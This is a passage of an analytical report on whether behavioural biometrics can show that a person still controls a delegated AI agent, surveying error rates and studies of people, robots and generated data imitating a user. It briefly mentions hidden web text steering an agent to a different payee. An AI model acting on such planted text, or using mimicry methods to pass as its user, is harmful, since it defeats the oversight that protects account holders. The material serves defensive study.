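# Behavioural biometrics as evidence that a human still controls a delegated AI agent, and the limits set by mimicry attacks

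## What a behavioural biometric measures and what control means

Behavioural biometrics are methods of recognising a person by how they act, such as the rhythm of their typing, the way they swipe a screen or move a mouse, or the angle at which they hold a phone. Their main use is continuous authentication, which checks throughout a session, not only at login, that the enrolled user is still the one acting. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (Mattukat and Lichter, 2026) lists fraud-detection companies, a health insurer and online exam proctors among those who sell or run such checks. These checks assume that a person is at the controls. But a delegated AI agent acts on a person's behalf with access the person gave it, so the person may touch nothing for much of the session. It is therefore unclear whether behavioural scores can still show that the person controls what happens, and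 how much that evidence is worth if someone can imitate the behaviour.

Suppose a bank customer asks an agent to pay the month's electricity bill. The agent opens the bank's website, and the customer types the password, hands the browser back and leaves the desk. Four minutes later, the agent has filled in the payee and the amount, and it clicks the button that sends the money. The bank has a valid session, a login whose typing rhythm matched the customer's, and four minutes of clicks and keystrokes that match nobody on file. It must decide whether its customer is still in charge. The customer may be watching from the sofa or may have forgotten about the payment. A flatmate may have sat down at the desk, or hidden text on a web page may have steered the agent to a different payee.

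Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025 and integrated into ChatGPT that July, was an early commercial agent of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), it takes screenshots of a page in its own remote browser and responds by typing, clicking and scrolling. OpenAI trained that first version to decline banking transactions, so the bill-paying case assumes an agent with wider permissions.

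### From movement to match score

Behavioural biometrics start with sensor data. A keyboard records when each key is pressed and released. A touchscreen records where the finger lands, how large an area it covers and sometimes how hard it presses. A phone's motion sensors record how the device tilts and shakes in the hand. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's rules for online identity, put keystroke patterns, mouse movements, screen pressure and phone angle in the same class as fingerprints and faces.

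Software then reduces the raw record to features, which are numbers that ideally differ more between people than within one person. For typing, the two classic features are dwell time, how long a key stays down, and flight time, the gap between releasing one key and pressing the next. If someone typing "bill" presses b at 0 milliseconds, releases it at 95 and presses i at 180, the first dwell time is 95 milliseconds and the first flight time is 85. Dimaratos and Pöhn (2024), in *Evaluation Scheme to Analyze Keystroke Dynamics Methods*, add the intervals from press to press and from release to release. On touchscreens they also include the position and area of each touch, how far the finger slides during it, and the angle of the phone. A person's habitual typos can also be a feature. For a swipe, the features include the start, end, speed and curve of its path.

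During enrolment, the system collects samples of behaviour while the user works and stores a summary of their features as the user's profile. It then extracts the same features from each new stretch of behaviour, computes a match score for how closely they fit the profile, and accepts the behaviour if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Some systems base the score on the distance between new and stored values, while others use a neural network. For *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion*, Hyakuda and Jing (2026) had ten people type while wearing a glove fitted with pressure and motion sensors, and trained a network to give the probability that each keystroke came from the enrolled user.

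The response to a low score is a matter of policy. *What is continuous authentication?*, an IBM guide by Chrystal China (2026), describes a graded response in which the system asks for the password or a second factor when risk is moderate and ends the session when risk is high. NIST permits much the same responses and also allows the system to alert support staff. NIST treats typing cadence as an optional signal for detecting fraud during a session, and it does not allow any biometric to be the sole means of logging in.

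Every later step depends on the profile. Mattukat and Lichter point out that injury, stress or a change of habit can shift a person's behaviour away from it. A system can update the profile as the user changes, but it then has to distinguish genuine changes from those an impostor introduces slowly and deliberately. Delegation can create the same problem without an attacker. If an agent works inside the user's session and the system keeps learning from all the input it receives, the profile will drift towards the agent's behaviour.

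### Error rates and the false-alarm problem

The false rejection rate is the share of the real user's samples that the system refuses, and the false acceptance rate is the share of impostor samples that it accepts. Raising the threshold score for acceptance increases false rejections and reduces false acceptances, and a modest change can make a large difference. *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms* (2026) describes a system that recognises faces rather than behaviour but also compares a running score with a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the system wrongly locked out the phone's owner in 27 of 121 recordings of everyday use, compared with 10 at 0.4. No unauthorised user got past it at either setting.

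Researchers often summarise both rates with the equal error rate, their shared value at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. It helps compare systems, but a bank would seldom operate at that threshold. In Hyakuda and Jing's experiment, decisions on single keystrokes had an equal error rate of 1.55%, but when false acceptances were limited to one in a thousand, the system rejected 13.62% of the real user's keystrokes.

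Such figures usually come from tests with zero-effort impostors, who are other people behaving normally and whose samples researchers compare with the user's profile. NIST requires biometric systems used for authentication to accept no more than 1 in 10,000 such impostors, but it also restricts the use of biometrics, partly because this rate does not account for active impersonation. A low false acceptance rate therefore does not show how well the system would resist a mimicry attack, which is a deliberate attempt by a person, machine or program to produce behaviour that the system accepts.

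False rejections are the more immediate nuisance, because continuous authentication repeats the test so often. As an illustration, take a system that checks the user once a minute with a false rejection rate of 2%, and assume that the checks are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in an hour is

1 − 0.98^60 ≈ 0.70,

or about 70%. The user would meet 1.2 false alarms an hour on average, and nearly ten in an eight-hour day. Bringing the hourly risk down to 5% would take a false rejection rate of about 0.085% per check, less than a twentieth of the original.

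*Keystroke Dynamics* (2023), a survey of the field, expresses error rates as waiting times. If the system decides after every N actions, a genuine user performs N/FRR actions on average before being wrongly locked out, and an impostor performs N/(1 − FAR) before being detected, where FRR and FAR are the false rejection and false acceptance rates. An FRR of 2% means one false alarm every 50 checks on average. *Fast Free-text Authentication via Instance-based Keystroke Dynamics* (2020) reports a working method that wrongly rejects a genuine user once every 3,483 keystrokes and rejects an impostor after 113. At 200 keystrokes a minute without pause, that is one false rejection about every 17 minutes, and about 34 seconds to reject an impostor.

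Real checks are not independent. A user with a sprained finger will fail several in a row, and the same user may pass them all on an ordinary day. The average would still be 1.2 false alarms an hour, but the alarms would cluster, and more hours would have none.

### Pooling scores, and the delay it adds

Designers therefore rarely let a single score lock anyone out. The crudest remedy is to wait for two failures in a row. Under the same illustrative assumptions, this cuts the hourly risk of a false alarm from 70% to about 2%, but delays the earliest possible lockout by a minute, to the second check. Waiting also helps an impostor. Dimaratos and Pöhn calculate the effect of allowing a second try after a refusal. A false rejection rate of 2% falls to 0.04%, but a false acceptance rate of 1% rises to 1.99%, because the impostor also gets a second try.

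Averaging is more common. Hyakuda and Jing average the scores of the last few keystrokes before comparing the result with the threshold:

| Keystrokes averaged | Equal error rate | False rejections when false acceptances are 0.1% | Delay before a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55% | 13.62% | 0.30 s |
| 3 | 0.53% | 3.09% | 0.77 s |
| 5 | 0.18% | 0.68% | 1.23 s |

The delay for W keystrokes is (W − 1) × 232.6 ms + 300 ms, where 232.6 ms is the median interval between keystrokes and 300 ms is how long the glove must keep recording after the last key press. The error rates had to be measured because neighbouring keystrokes share much of the same sensor data, so their scores are correlated, and a calculation that treated them as independent would misstate the gain. The experiment tested only one enrolled user, against nine impostors.

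The system in *Two-Dimensional Dynamic Fusion for Continuous Authentication* (Attrapadung, Hanaoka and colleagues, 2023) instead averages whatever scores arrive within a period of time called the "authentication window". If the average is too low, the phone locks and the user must enter a PIN or present a fingerprint. The window can be shorter in a public place or while a sensitive app is open.

Pooling scores can make detection faster overall. *Quickest Intruder Detection for Multiple User Active Authentication* (Perera, Fierrez and Patel, 2020) describes a method that adds log(f₁(s)/f₀(s)) to a running total for each new score s, where f₁ is how likely that score would be from an intruder and f₀ how likely from the owner. The system declares an intrusion once the total passes a limit. The method was tested on face images with the chance of a false detection fixed at 2%. On the harder of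 two datasets, with one enrolled user, catching an intruder took about 73 observations on average using single scores and fewer than six using the running total. Single-score detection is slower because only extreme scores can trigger it without causing too many false alarms, and most of an intruder's scores are not extreme.

All of these methods count observations, so a buffer of five keystrokes fills in about a second while somebody is typing and does not fill when nobody is.

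### Four parts of control

A bank that wants to know whether its customer controls an agent could be asking about presence, identity, attention or authorisation. Presence means that a living person is producing the input. Identity means that this person is the enrolled user. Attention means that the person is following and evaluating what the agent does, and authorisation means that the person approved this particular action.

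W3C's *Web Authentication*, the specification behind passkeys, makes a similar distinction between user presence, user verification and user consent. A test of user presence is typically a touch on a device, and by definition does not establish who touched it. User verification aims to tell individuals apart, for instance by PIN or fingerprint, although the specification warns that several people may share one device and its PIN. User consent includes reading and understanding the prompt.

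The bill-paying case shows that one of the four can be present without the others. If the flatmate sits down and scrolls through the payment page, a person is present but has the wrong identity. If the customer comes back and answers email in another window while the agent pays, software on the laptop may report an excellent match every minute, yet the customer may not know which payee the agent chose. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes users who stay involved in an agent's work but accept its output without properly evaluating it, so closer involvement does not guarantee attention either.

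Identity is a partial exception, because identifying whoever is producing the input requires someone to be producing it. However, a system can keep relying on an old identity result after the person has left. Access tokens, the digital credentials that let software act for a user, are designed to allow this. NIST forbids services from treating a token alone as a sign that the user is present, because it may stay valid long after the user has left. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that agent tasks can run for hours or days without anyone authenticating again, and that the mechanisms that establish who holds a token do not determine which actions it authorises.

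A customer may be attentive without giving any input, for example when reading every step the agent takes without touching the device. Watching is also different from approving, since the customer may notice the wrong payee only as the agent clicks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking the user only after an irreversible step as "notification rather than control".

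Authorisation without attention is probably the most familiar of these failures. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approves an agent's requests without much thought because they are rushing to finish something. NIST no longer accepts login prompts that ask people to compare two codes and press approve, because people press approve without comparing them. Authorisation can also long outlast presence. A customer who told an agent last month to pay every electricity bill may be asleep when it pays one. Authorisation can also be too coarse. Someone who approves a plan to "pay the bill" has not approved a mistyped account number, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that someone reviewing a high-level plan cannot catch such an error. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar,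 2026) calls for explicit human authorisation before an agent performs any critical task.

A behavioural score is most directly evidence of identity. It is evidence that a person is present only to the extent that software could not have produced the same input. Attention must be inferred from the fact that the person did something, and the score is evidence of authorisation only when the scored gesture is itself the approval of a stated action. NIST notes that a phone's front camera may capture the owner's face while they are using the phone for something else, so the capture does not by itself show that they meant to authenticate. Similarly, keystrokes scored in the background do not by themselves show that the person typing meant to authenticate.

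### What is left to score after delegation

Mattukat and Lichter say continuous authentication should establish whether a session is "still being operated by its legitimate user". When a delegated agent is operating the session, the answer is no, even if everything is happening as the customer wants. There are now two streams of input, the customer's and the agent's, and a bank has to be clear about which one it is scoring.

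The payment page receives the agent's input, and comparing that input with the customer's profile makes little sense. A low score would correctly indicate that the customer isn't typing, but it would block an errand the customer asked for. A high score would mean only that the agent's typing happened to resemble the customer's, or that someone had made it do so. The input might reveal that software is acting. The usual proposal for identifying that software is to give it its own credentials, and Chrystal China accordingly counts AI agents among "nonhuman identities" that hold keys and tokens.

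The supervisor's input is what the customer still does by hand, and there is little of it. OpenAI's description of Operator gives a fair list. The user types an instruction, takes over the browser to enter passwords and payment details, confirms significant actions such as placing an order or sending an email, and must supervise closely in a "watch mode" on sensitive sites. If the supervisor is using a phone, the phone's motion in the hand provides a little more input.

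Little of this resembles the long runs of typing that the pooling methods were built for. The instruction "Pay this month's electricity bill from my current account." is 58 characters, about half of the 113 keystrokes that the free-text method of 2020 needed on average to reject an impostor. Operator also lets users save instructions for repeated tasks, so they may start next month's payment with a click. A confirmation is another click or a tap, and it may be the only observation for several minutes, with no others to average it with. Users can run several Operator tasks at once, so activity in one is weak evidence of attention to another.

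Much of the customer's input while supervising the agent also never reaches the bank, which holds the behavioural profile. The customer types instructions into the agent company's app, so the bank doesn't receive those keystrokes. When the customer takes over from the agent, their input does reach the bank's page, but through a remote browser, which may alter its timing. Approvals in the bank's own phone app reach the bank directly.

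When a user provides no input, there is no score, and the designer has to decide how the system should respond. The system that Attrapadung and colleagues propose locks the device if no successful match arrives within a set window. If the same rule were applied to a customer supervising an agent, a short window would stop the payment while the customer was still watching. A window long enough to avoid this would also let the payment continue after the customer had left the building. An older safeguard, the inactivity timeout, also fails here. Under NIST's rules, session activity resets the timer, which is sensible when only the user can generate activity. But an agent that clicks every few seconds keeps the session open until it reaches any overall time limit the bank has set.

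## Laboratory tests of recognising a user by typing, touch and movement

A bank that receives a few keystrokes or taps from someone supervising an agent first needs to know whether that person is its customer. The easiest impostor to catch is one who doesn't try to imitate anyone, and people have caught such impostors by ear since the nineteenth century. *Mouse Dynamics Behavioral Biometrics* (Khan, Devlen and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to telegraph offices, where a dispatcher could tell operators apart by the rhythm of their keys. An IBM researcher collected typing data for the same purpose in the 1970s, and research on mouse movement picked up only around 2000.

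Equal error rates in current laboratory work range from well under 1% to more than 25%. Much of that spread appears to come from how researchers ran the tests.

### Typing

The most demanding recent test of typing also produced some of the weakest results. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (Parkinson, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 85 people typing each of 40 set passwords, six to twelve characters long, on computer keyboards four times a week for eight weeks. The study trained its systems on some of these people and tested them on others, comparing a user's profile with new typing from that user and from up to 16 others typing the same password. The best of the four systems had an equal error rate of 14.6% when the profile and the new typing came from the same week.

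That system follows the 2024 TypeFormer design. Parkinson and colleagues consider TypeFormer and its predecessor, TypeNet (2022), the leading approach to recognising users by typing. Both use a neural network to convert each typing sample into a point in an abstract space. Training moves one person's points closer together and further from other people's. A user's profile is the centre of their enrolment points, and the match score falls as a new sample's distance from that centre increases.

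Older methods that compare key timings directly remain popular because they are transparent, and they are still competitive on small datasets. In Killourhy and Maxion's well-known 2009 benchmark, one such method had an equal error rate of 9.6%. A similar method had a rate of 21.0% on the eight-week data. Parkinson and colleagues attributed the difference to a harder test but could not isolate the cause. TypeFormer could probably also do better than the 14.6% they reported, because it was designed to learn from thousands of typists.

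The results are even worse at the stricter threshold a bank would want. Hyakuda and Jing expect a deployed system to keep false acceptances to 0.1%. At that threshold, the four password systems rejected between 94% and 99% of genuine samples, pooled over all the weeks. Hyakuda and Jing's own system did far better, but it had only one enrolled user, who wore a sensor glove.

Results for typing on phones are hard to line up. Dimaratos and Pöhn compare three older experiments:

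- 94 people typed one password 30 times, with an equal error rate of about 2.6%
- 22 people typed a six-digit code 100 times, with 7.9%
- 17 people typed a message five times, with 12.2%

The first figure is converted from an accuracy of 97.4%, and the conversion holds only if the system ran at its equal-error threshold. Dimaratos and Pöhn warn that the data and set-ups differ too much for a ranking. Some published figures are also inconsistent within the same paper. *A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2025) gives one simple method an equal error rate of about 35% on four public datasets in its text, but 10% to 21% in its graphs.

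### Touch and phone motion

Touch has produced one of the lowest error rates. In *BioMoTouch* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 38 volunteers sat holding an LG Nexus 5 phone and each pressed a marked area of the screen with a thumb 400 times. Each recording lasted 0.8 seconds. Presses from 15 volunteers trained the network that extracts features, and the other 23 served as enrolled users. Against impostors who pressed in their own way, a single press gave an equal error rate of 0.27%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of genuine presses accepted and the share of impostor presses refused, was 99.71%. The team tested deliberate imitation separately.

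The system combines the phone's motion sensors with the touchscreen's raw electrical image of the finger. That image partly reflects the shape of the finger and its bones, so the system recognises anatomy as well as behaviour. With the motion sensors alone, the equal error rate was 1.02%, a strong result for phone motion.

Earlier work on phone motion often tried to recognise people by their walk. *Continuous Authentication of Users to Robotic Technologies Using Behavioural Biometrics* (Almohamade, 2022) lists three such experiments from 2012 to 2017, with 35 to 51 people each and equal error rates of about 7% to 13%. It also lists two studies of touch gestures from 2012 and 2013, with 41 and 30 people and equal error rates of up to 4%. The newer system learns its features from the data and needs much less of the user's behaviour than a stretch of walking.

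A sample of this size cannot establish very low error rates. NIST's ceiling for false acceptances is 1 in 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a system's true rate is below that ceiling takes about 30,000 independent impostor attempts, even if the system makes no errors. Twenty-three enrolled users with at most 37 possible impostors each make at most 851 pairs, and repeated presses by the same pair are not independent.

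### Mouse movement

In *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication*, Li, Devlen and Hou (2026) turned mouse movement into pictures and fed them to a network already trained on photographs. Each picture encodes 125 movement events, including the distances between cursor positions and the cursor speed. The researchers used four public datasets of 10 to 28 people working on laptops and desktop computers. When each decision used one picture, their best equal error rates ranged from 0.59% on one dataset to 12.70% on the hardest test.

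A 2020 method drew the cursor's path as a picture, without its speed. Adding speed lowered the error in most comparisons. Li and colleagues still judged it impractical to authenticate a user from a single picture, and they averaged the scores of several pictures to make decisions more reliable.

### Operating a robot

In a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, Almohamade tested whether a robot can keep recognising its operator from the work itself, an early test close to supervising a machine. In the first experiment, 30 people each guided an industrial robot arm's pointer by hand through a maze 15 times, while sensors in the arm recorded force and twist ten times a second. The system was trained on each person's first nine runs and tested on the last six. It accepted 96.1% of genuine runs and had a false acceptance rate of 0.13%. With data from only a third of a run, it accepted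 87.4% of genuine runs.

Almohamade then added a running trust score, which starts at 100 and locks the operator out below 80. After each run, the classifier gives a probability p that the operator is the enrolled user, and the score changes as follows:

- p of 0.5 or more: add 7.5, up to a maximum of 100
- p from 0.3 to 0.5: subtract 7.5
- p below 0.3: subtract 30

One very poor match therefore ends the session at once, because it lowers the score by 30, from 100 to 70. Three middling matches in a row also end it, by lowering the score to 77.5. On average, impostors lasted one run and genuine users completed 5.23 of their six.

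The second experiment used public recordings of 13 people who wore a sensor glove while turning screws, carrying loads and untying knots. The system accepted 99.5% of genuine samples when each was a whole trial of about 90 seconds, and 88.4% when each was 15 seconds long.

The third test most closely resembles an office worker using an agent. Thirty-two people used a mouse to move a ball through an on-screen maze, and a simulated robot arm followed the ball. The better of the two main classifiers had an equal error rate of about 8% when given three-second stretches of movement. However, these operators steered the robot the whole time, whereas a customer who has delegated a payment leaves the agent to choose its own clicks.

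### What flatters a laboratory figure

Tests on the mouse datasets can make a system look better than it would be in use. For three of the four datasets, Li and colleagues trained on the first two thirds of every session and tested on the last third. The user was probably in the same chair and mood, using the same mouse, for both parts, so a good result does not show that the system would recognise that user on another day.

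Random splits mix training and test data even more thoroughly. Almohamade scored the robot-arm data both ways. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, accepted 74% of genuine runs when a random 35% of all runs formed the test set, but 51% when the test set was each person's last six runs. A random forest, another standard classifier, did better on the last six runs, accepting 94% compared with 85% on the random split. The choice of split can therefore change a result by more than 20 percentage points, and a random split does not always give the better score.

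A system can also recognise users partly by their equipment. The lowest error rate in the mouse study came from a dataset of 21 people who had used their own computers. The equal error rate was 0.82% when the picture showed both the cursor's path and its position on the screen, but 9.85% when Li and colleagues removed the position by centring the path. The system was presumably recognising the user's screen and usual arrangement of windows as well as the movement. Those cues would be less help in detecting a flatmate on the customer's laptop, who would have the same screen and perhaps the same windows.

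Impostors are also easier to detect when the system has been trained on their data. The smallest mouse dataset, with ten users, includes sessions by impostors who were absent from the training data. The best system had an equal error rate of 5.21% when the other nine users served as impostors and 12.70% against the unseen ones. For the 2020 path-drawing method, the rate rose from 7.17% to 23.55%. A bank cannot train on everyone who might pick up a customer's phone, so the higher rates are closer to what it would face.

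Almohamade's false acceptance rate for the robot arm has a related weakness. The classifier assigns every run to whichever of the 30 known people fits best, so each mistake counts against only one of the 29 wrong names. That fixes the false acceptance rate at

(100% − 96.11%) / 29 ≈ 0.13%.

The figure does not cover an outsider, whom the classifier would also have to assign to one of the 30.

Controlled conditions also improve results. The face-recognition system in *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms* wrongly locked out the phone's owner in 27 everyday recordings, but in no controlled ones at the same threshold. In 21 of the 27 failures, something made the face harder to see. Ling and colleagues tested their touch system under different conditions with eight people and found smaller losses in accuracy. The equal error rate rose from 0.37% sitting to 1.48% walking,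 and from 0.27% with a dry finger to 1.24% with a wet one.

### Change over time, and the users an average hides

People's typing drifts quickly, which makes them harder to recognise in the weeks after enrolment. The best system that Parkinson and colleagues tested had an equal error rate of 14.6% in the week of enrolment, 18.4% a week later and 25.5% after seven weeks. All four systems got worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The researchers reset the threshold for each time gap, so these figures do not show how a live system with one fixed threshold would perform. Partway through, a COVID-19 lockdown moved participants from university computers to their own. This change was associated with an increase in error of only about half a percentage point, less than the increase associated with the delay since enrolment.

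The touch system held up better, though it was tested on a much smaller group. When eight people repeated their presses over five weeks, the equal error rate was 0.27% in the first week, peaked at 1.08% in the third and was 0.98% in the fifth.

Averages like these can hide a few users for whom a system barely works. Sixteen of Almohamade's participants returned to the robot arm after about 40 days and did 15 more runs each. The system refused 26 of the 240 runs, or about 11%. Three people accounted for 19 of those refusals (seven, seven and five), and nine people had none. Error rates in the password study also varied between groups. In one test group of about 17 people, TypeFormer's equal error rate was 17% to 19%, depending on the training run, and in another it was 26% to 27%.

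These systems may work badly for people with an injury or a disability, but none of the experiments reports separate results for them or for users of assistive technology. Parkinson and colleagues did not even have a breakdown by age, handedness or typing skill. Dimaratos and Pöhn list universality as a requirement for any biometric, meaning that as many people as possible can use the system. They also define a failure-to-enrol rate, the share of potential users from whom the system cannot record usable behaviour. An equal error rate excludes these people, because a system cannot falsely reject someone who has no profile.

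Some of the effects can reasonably be inferred. A customer who dictates produces no keystrokes to score, and one who points with a head tracker will not match a profile made with a mouse. A tremor that varies from day to day could widen the range of behaviour that the profile must accept, making it easier for an impostor to pass. Almohamade also names fatigue and mood swings as causes of false rejection. A bank has no reason to turn away a tired customer, but Almohamade suggests that detecting these states may be desirable in a factory, where a tired operator should not be running a robot.

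### How much input a decision takes

| Behaviour | Study | People | Input per decision | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing a set password | Parkinson and colleagues | 85 | 6 to 12 characters | 14.6% in the same week |
| Typing in a sensor glove | Hyakuda and Jing | 10 | 5 keystrokes | 0.18% |
| Thumb press, touch and motion | Ling and colleagues | 38 | 0.8 seconds | 0.27% |
| Thumb press, motion only | Ling and colleagues | 38 | 0.8 seconds | 1.02% |
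| Mouse movement, unseen impostors | Li and colleagues | 10 | 125 movement events | 12.70% |
| Steering a simulated robot by mouse | Almohamade | 32 | 3 seconds | about 8% |

None of these studies involved an AI agent, so any comparison with a supervisor's input is an inference. For typing, the closest match is when the customer takes over the browser to enter a password, which gives the system a familiar text of about the right length. Recognising the customer may be somewhat easier than recognising the experiment's participants, because customers type their own passwords far more often. Khan and colleagues describe classic reaction-time experiments in which practised people responded more consistently than unpractised ones. An instruction to the agent is harder to use because its wording changes each time and, although it is longer than a password, it may still be too short for a free-text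 method.

Approving an action with a mouse produces very little data for recognising the user. Li and colleagues found that one sample of 125 mouse events was too little for a decision, and they discarded clicks. If the computer reports the cursor's position 100 times a second, 125 events take 1.25 seconds of uninterrupted movement. A large, clear approval button produces even fewer events, because easier movements take less time. Under Fitts's law, a standard model of pointing that Khan and colleagues discuss, the difficulty of hitting a target is log₂(2A/W), where A is the distance to the target and W its width. A button 200 pixels wide and 400 pixels away has a difficulty of 2 bits, while a link 20 pixels wide at the same distance has a difficulty of about 5.3 bits.

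A tap on a phone looks more promising, since Ling and colleagues needed only one press, though that press lasted 0.8 seconds, longer than a casual tap. The touchscreen recorded 20 images a second and the motion sensors 200 readings, so each press supplied 16 images and 160 readings. A 0.1-second tap would supply two images and 20 readings. The prototype also used special software to read the raw touchscreen image, and a bank's app might have to rely on the motion sensors alone. Asking the customer to hold the approval button for about a second, or to enter a PIN, would be closer to what the experiments measured. In a further test, 17 people entered the same four-digit PIN, and the equal error rate was 0.19%.

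## Experiments in which people or programs imitate a user

The impostors in those tests did not try to imitate the user. A flatmate who wants to approve a payment on the customer's phone may have watched the customer use it for a year, and malware on the customer's laptop may have recorded every mouse movement. Behavioural biometrics have mostly done badly against such attackers. Systems that accepted a few per cent of ordinary impostors accepted most people who deliberately copied a user. Two systems that combine several kinds of measurement did much better, though in small tests. All of these attackers had to pass as one particular person, which is a different task from passing as human.

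### What the attacker has access to

Agrawal, Mehrotra and colleagues (2022), in *GANTouch*, grade attacks on touch-based systems by what the attacker must be able to do. An attacker may be able to inject data straight into the authentication software without touching the screen, may hold samples of the victim's behaviour, or may be able to reproduce that behaviour live, through a trained person or a robot. The grades combine these abilities:

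- Minimal effort: the attacker can inject data but has no samples from the victim.
- Moderate effort: the attacker can inject data and has samples.
- High effort: the attacker has samples and reproduces the behaviour live on the device.

Zero-effort impostors are the lowest grade of attacker, since researchers only feed other people's recordings into the system. Malware that has recorded the customer and can feed data to the bank's software is a moderate-effort attacker. A flatmate who imitates the customer by hand is a high-effort attacker. Agrawal and colleagues consider high-effort attacks difficult to detect, because a person touching a screen does not modify the device.

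The grades rank attackers by effort, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Some of the high-effort attackers described below needed less than two minutes of preparation.

### People who learn to type or swipe like someone else

Studies disagree about how well people can copy another person's typing. In a 2007 master's thesis, Rundhaug gave 21 people feedback on their attempts, but the feedback brought their typing only 9.7% closer to the victim's, which suggested that people are poor at it. Tey, Gupta and Gao (2013), in *I can be You*, tested 84 attackers and concluded that people can copy typing well.

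Each attacker spent at least 30 minutes practising, with feedback, to imitate how one of ten victims typed one of two eight-character passwords. The attackers had the victim's average timings but did not know how much those timings varied. The system compares key timings directly and was the best of the 14 methods in Killourhy and Maxion's 2009 benchmark. Before training, when the attackers typed in their own way, it accepted 24% of their entries for the easier password and 20% for the harder one. After training, it accepted 63% and 42%.

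The last two figures overstate the attackers' improvement because they count only each person's best 20 consecutive tries, whereas the earlier figures count every try. Some of the rise would have appeared even if nobody had learned anything. Tey and colleagues justify the choice by arguing that early tries show people still learning, not the result of that learning. With all tries counted both times, acceptance rose to 47% for the easier password and 29% for the harder one, and the second rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Even when only the best 20 tries after training were counted, 16 of the 84 attackers did worse than before training.

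The study's better-known success rate of 99% comes from 14 attackers whom the researchers picked for their aptitude and interest. They had the victim's full profile, up to two hours and a bonus for doing well, and again only their best 20 tries counted. The figure is a reasonable estimate of what a gifted attacker with a stolen profile could do to this system in 2013. Moving the threshold would not have kept such attackers out. For one victim, the equal error rate was 20% against ordinary impostors and 70% against her two trained attackers.

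One attacker needed no training because she happened to type like her victim, and the system accepted more than 80% of her entries when she typed normally. Neither typing speed nor consistency predicted who would become a good imitator.

Touch seemed safer because someone watching a swipe cannot see its pressure or acceleration. Khan, Hengartner and Vogel tested that assumption on three systems in their 2016 paper, *Targeted Mimicry Attacks on Touch Input Based Implicit Authentication Schemes*. (Hassan Khan is not the Khan of the mouse-movement survey.) The researchers recruited 32 attackers and formed 256 attacker-victim pairs. In half the pairs the attacker watched a short video of the victim, and in the other half practised with feedback based on the victim's recorded touches. They told the attackers in simple terms what the system measured, and set each system strictly enough to refuse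 the phone's owner 20% of the time.

| System | Ordinary impostors accepted | Attacks that succeeded after watching | Attacks that succeeded after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touchalytics | 0.4% | 75% | 81% |
| LXG | 4% | 78% | 82% |
| SilentSense | 0.2% | 92% | 91% |

The first column gives the chance that a single run of eight swipes passes, whereas attackers could retry after a failure, and an attack counted as a success if any run passed. First attempts are therefore a fairer comparison. About 73% of the successful attacks after watching, and 85% of those after practice, worked the first time, or roughly 61% and 73% of all attacks. Both rates are still at least 15 times the rate for ordinary impostors on the weakest of the three systems.

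The attackers also needed little time or knowledge. Of those who succeeded after watching, 90% had watched the video for less than two minutes. Ten people who knew only that the system used touch and the way the phone was held succeeded 50% to 80% of the time, depending on the system. Ten of the original attackers watched a new victim, returned a week later with only their notes, and succeeded 80% to 90% of the time. A stricter threshold barely helped. When Khan and colleagues reran the recorded attacks with the systems set to reject the owner 35% of the time, which would make a phone nearly unusable, 77% of the attacks after watching and 83% of those after practice still succeeded.

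The attackers had some advantages. They used the same model of phone as their victims, performed similar tasks and imitated one direction of swipe at a time. The study also left out taps, which carry too little information to tell people apart well.

### Whether repeated checks wear an imitator down

Continuous authentication has an answer to high error rates, which is that an attacker must pass many checks. Agrawal and colleagues put it as a formula. If an attacker gets past the login with probability p and passes each later check with probability q, the chance of surviving n checks is

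p × qⁿ.

If the attacker is already past the login, p is 1. An ordinary impostor against LXG, with q at 4%, would then pass three checks about once in 16,000 attempts. A practised imitator with q at 73% would pass three checks 39% of the time and ten checks 4% of the time.

The formula assumes that the checks are independent, which is probably wrong for imitators. Khan and colleagues point out that someone who has learned to swipe like the victim can keep doing so. Their trained attackers had to pass two runs in a row at each stage of training before they could attempt the real attack. An imitator's true chance of passing ten checks is therefore likely to be well above 4%. Repetition also gives no protection when there is only one check, such as when a supervisor's only input is to approve a payment.

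### Machines that touch the screen

In 2013, Serwadda and Phoha used a Lego robot instead of a person to imitate users. According to Khan and colleagues, the robot raised a touch system's equal error rate from 5% to 50%, which is no better than chance. The robot failed against up to 40% of victims because their touch was too different from other people's.

Accounts differ on whether the robot attack needed data from the victim. Agrawal and colleagues describe the robot as trained to match the target's swipes, while Khan and colleagues say that it used traits common to many users and needed no recordings of the victim. Khan and colleagues' version would be more worrying for a bank, since the attacker would not need to get near the customer beforehand. It would also explain why people with unusual habits were safer from the robot. In Khan and colleagues' experiment with human imitators, who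 did study their victims, no victim was significantly easier or harder to imitate than the others.

A robot standing over a phone is conspicuous, and Khan and colleagues doubt that it would be practical in an office. Even so, the robot made real contact with the phone's screen, which shows that a physical touch does not prove a person made it, though it is often taken as proof.

### Replayed and generated behaviour

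An attacker who can inject data does not need a robot or a skilled typist to imitate a user. Researchers have tested attacks that feed stolen or forged typing samples to continuous authentication systems. Agrawal and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had reported how well touch-based systems resist equivalent attacks.

The success rate of a perfect copy can be predicted without an experiment. Tan, Iacovazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Remote User Authentication Using Behavioural Mouse Dynamics*, observe that a program that reproduced a user's behaviour exactly would be accepted about as often as the user. If a system wrongly rejects its user 2% of the time, it would accept the copy 98% of the time. A better match score cannot fix this, because the copy does match the user's behaviour. The system would need other evidence, such as an exact repetition or the route by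 which the data arrived.

Tan and colleagues tested generated mouse movements that imitated a victim's without copying them exactly. They assumed that malware had recorded the victim's movements but that the attacker could not see the authentication model, its training data or its decisions. They tested a support vector machine and a neural network on two public sets of recordings, one of 10 people and one of 23. The success rate is the share of generated movements that the model classified as the victim's.

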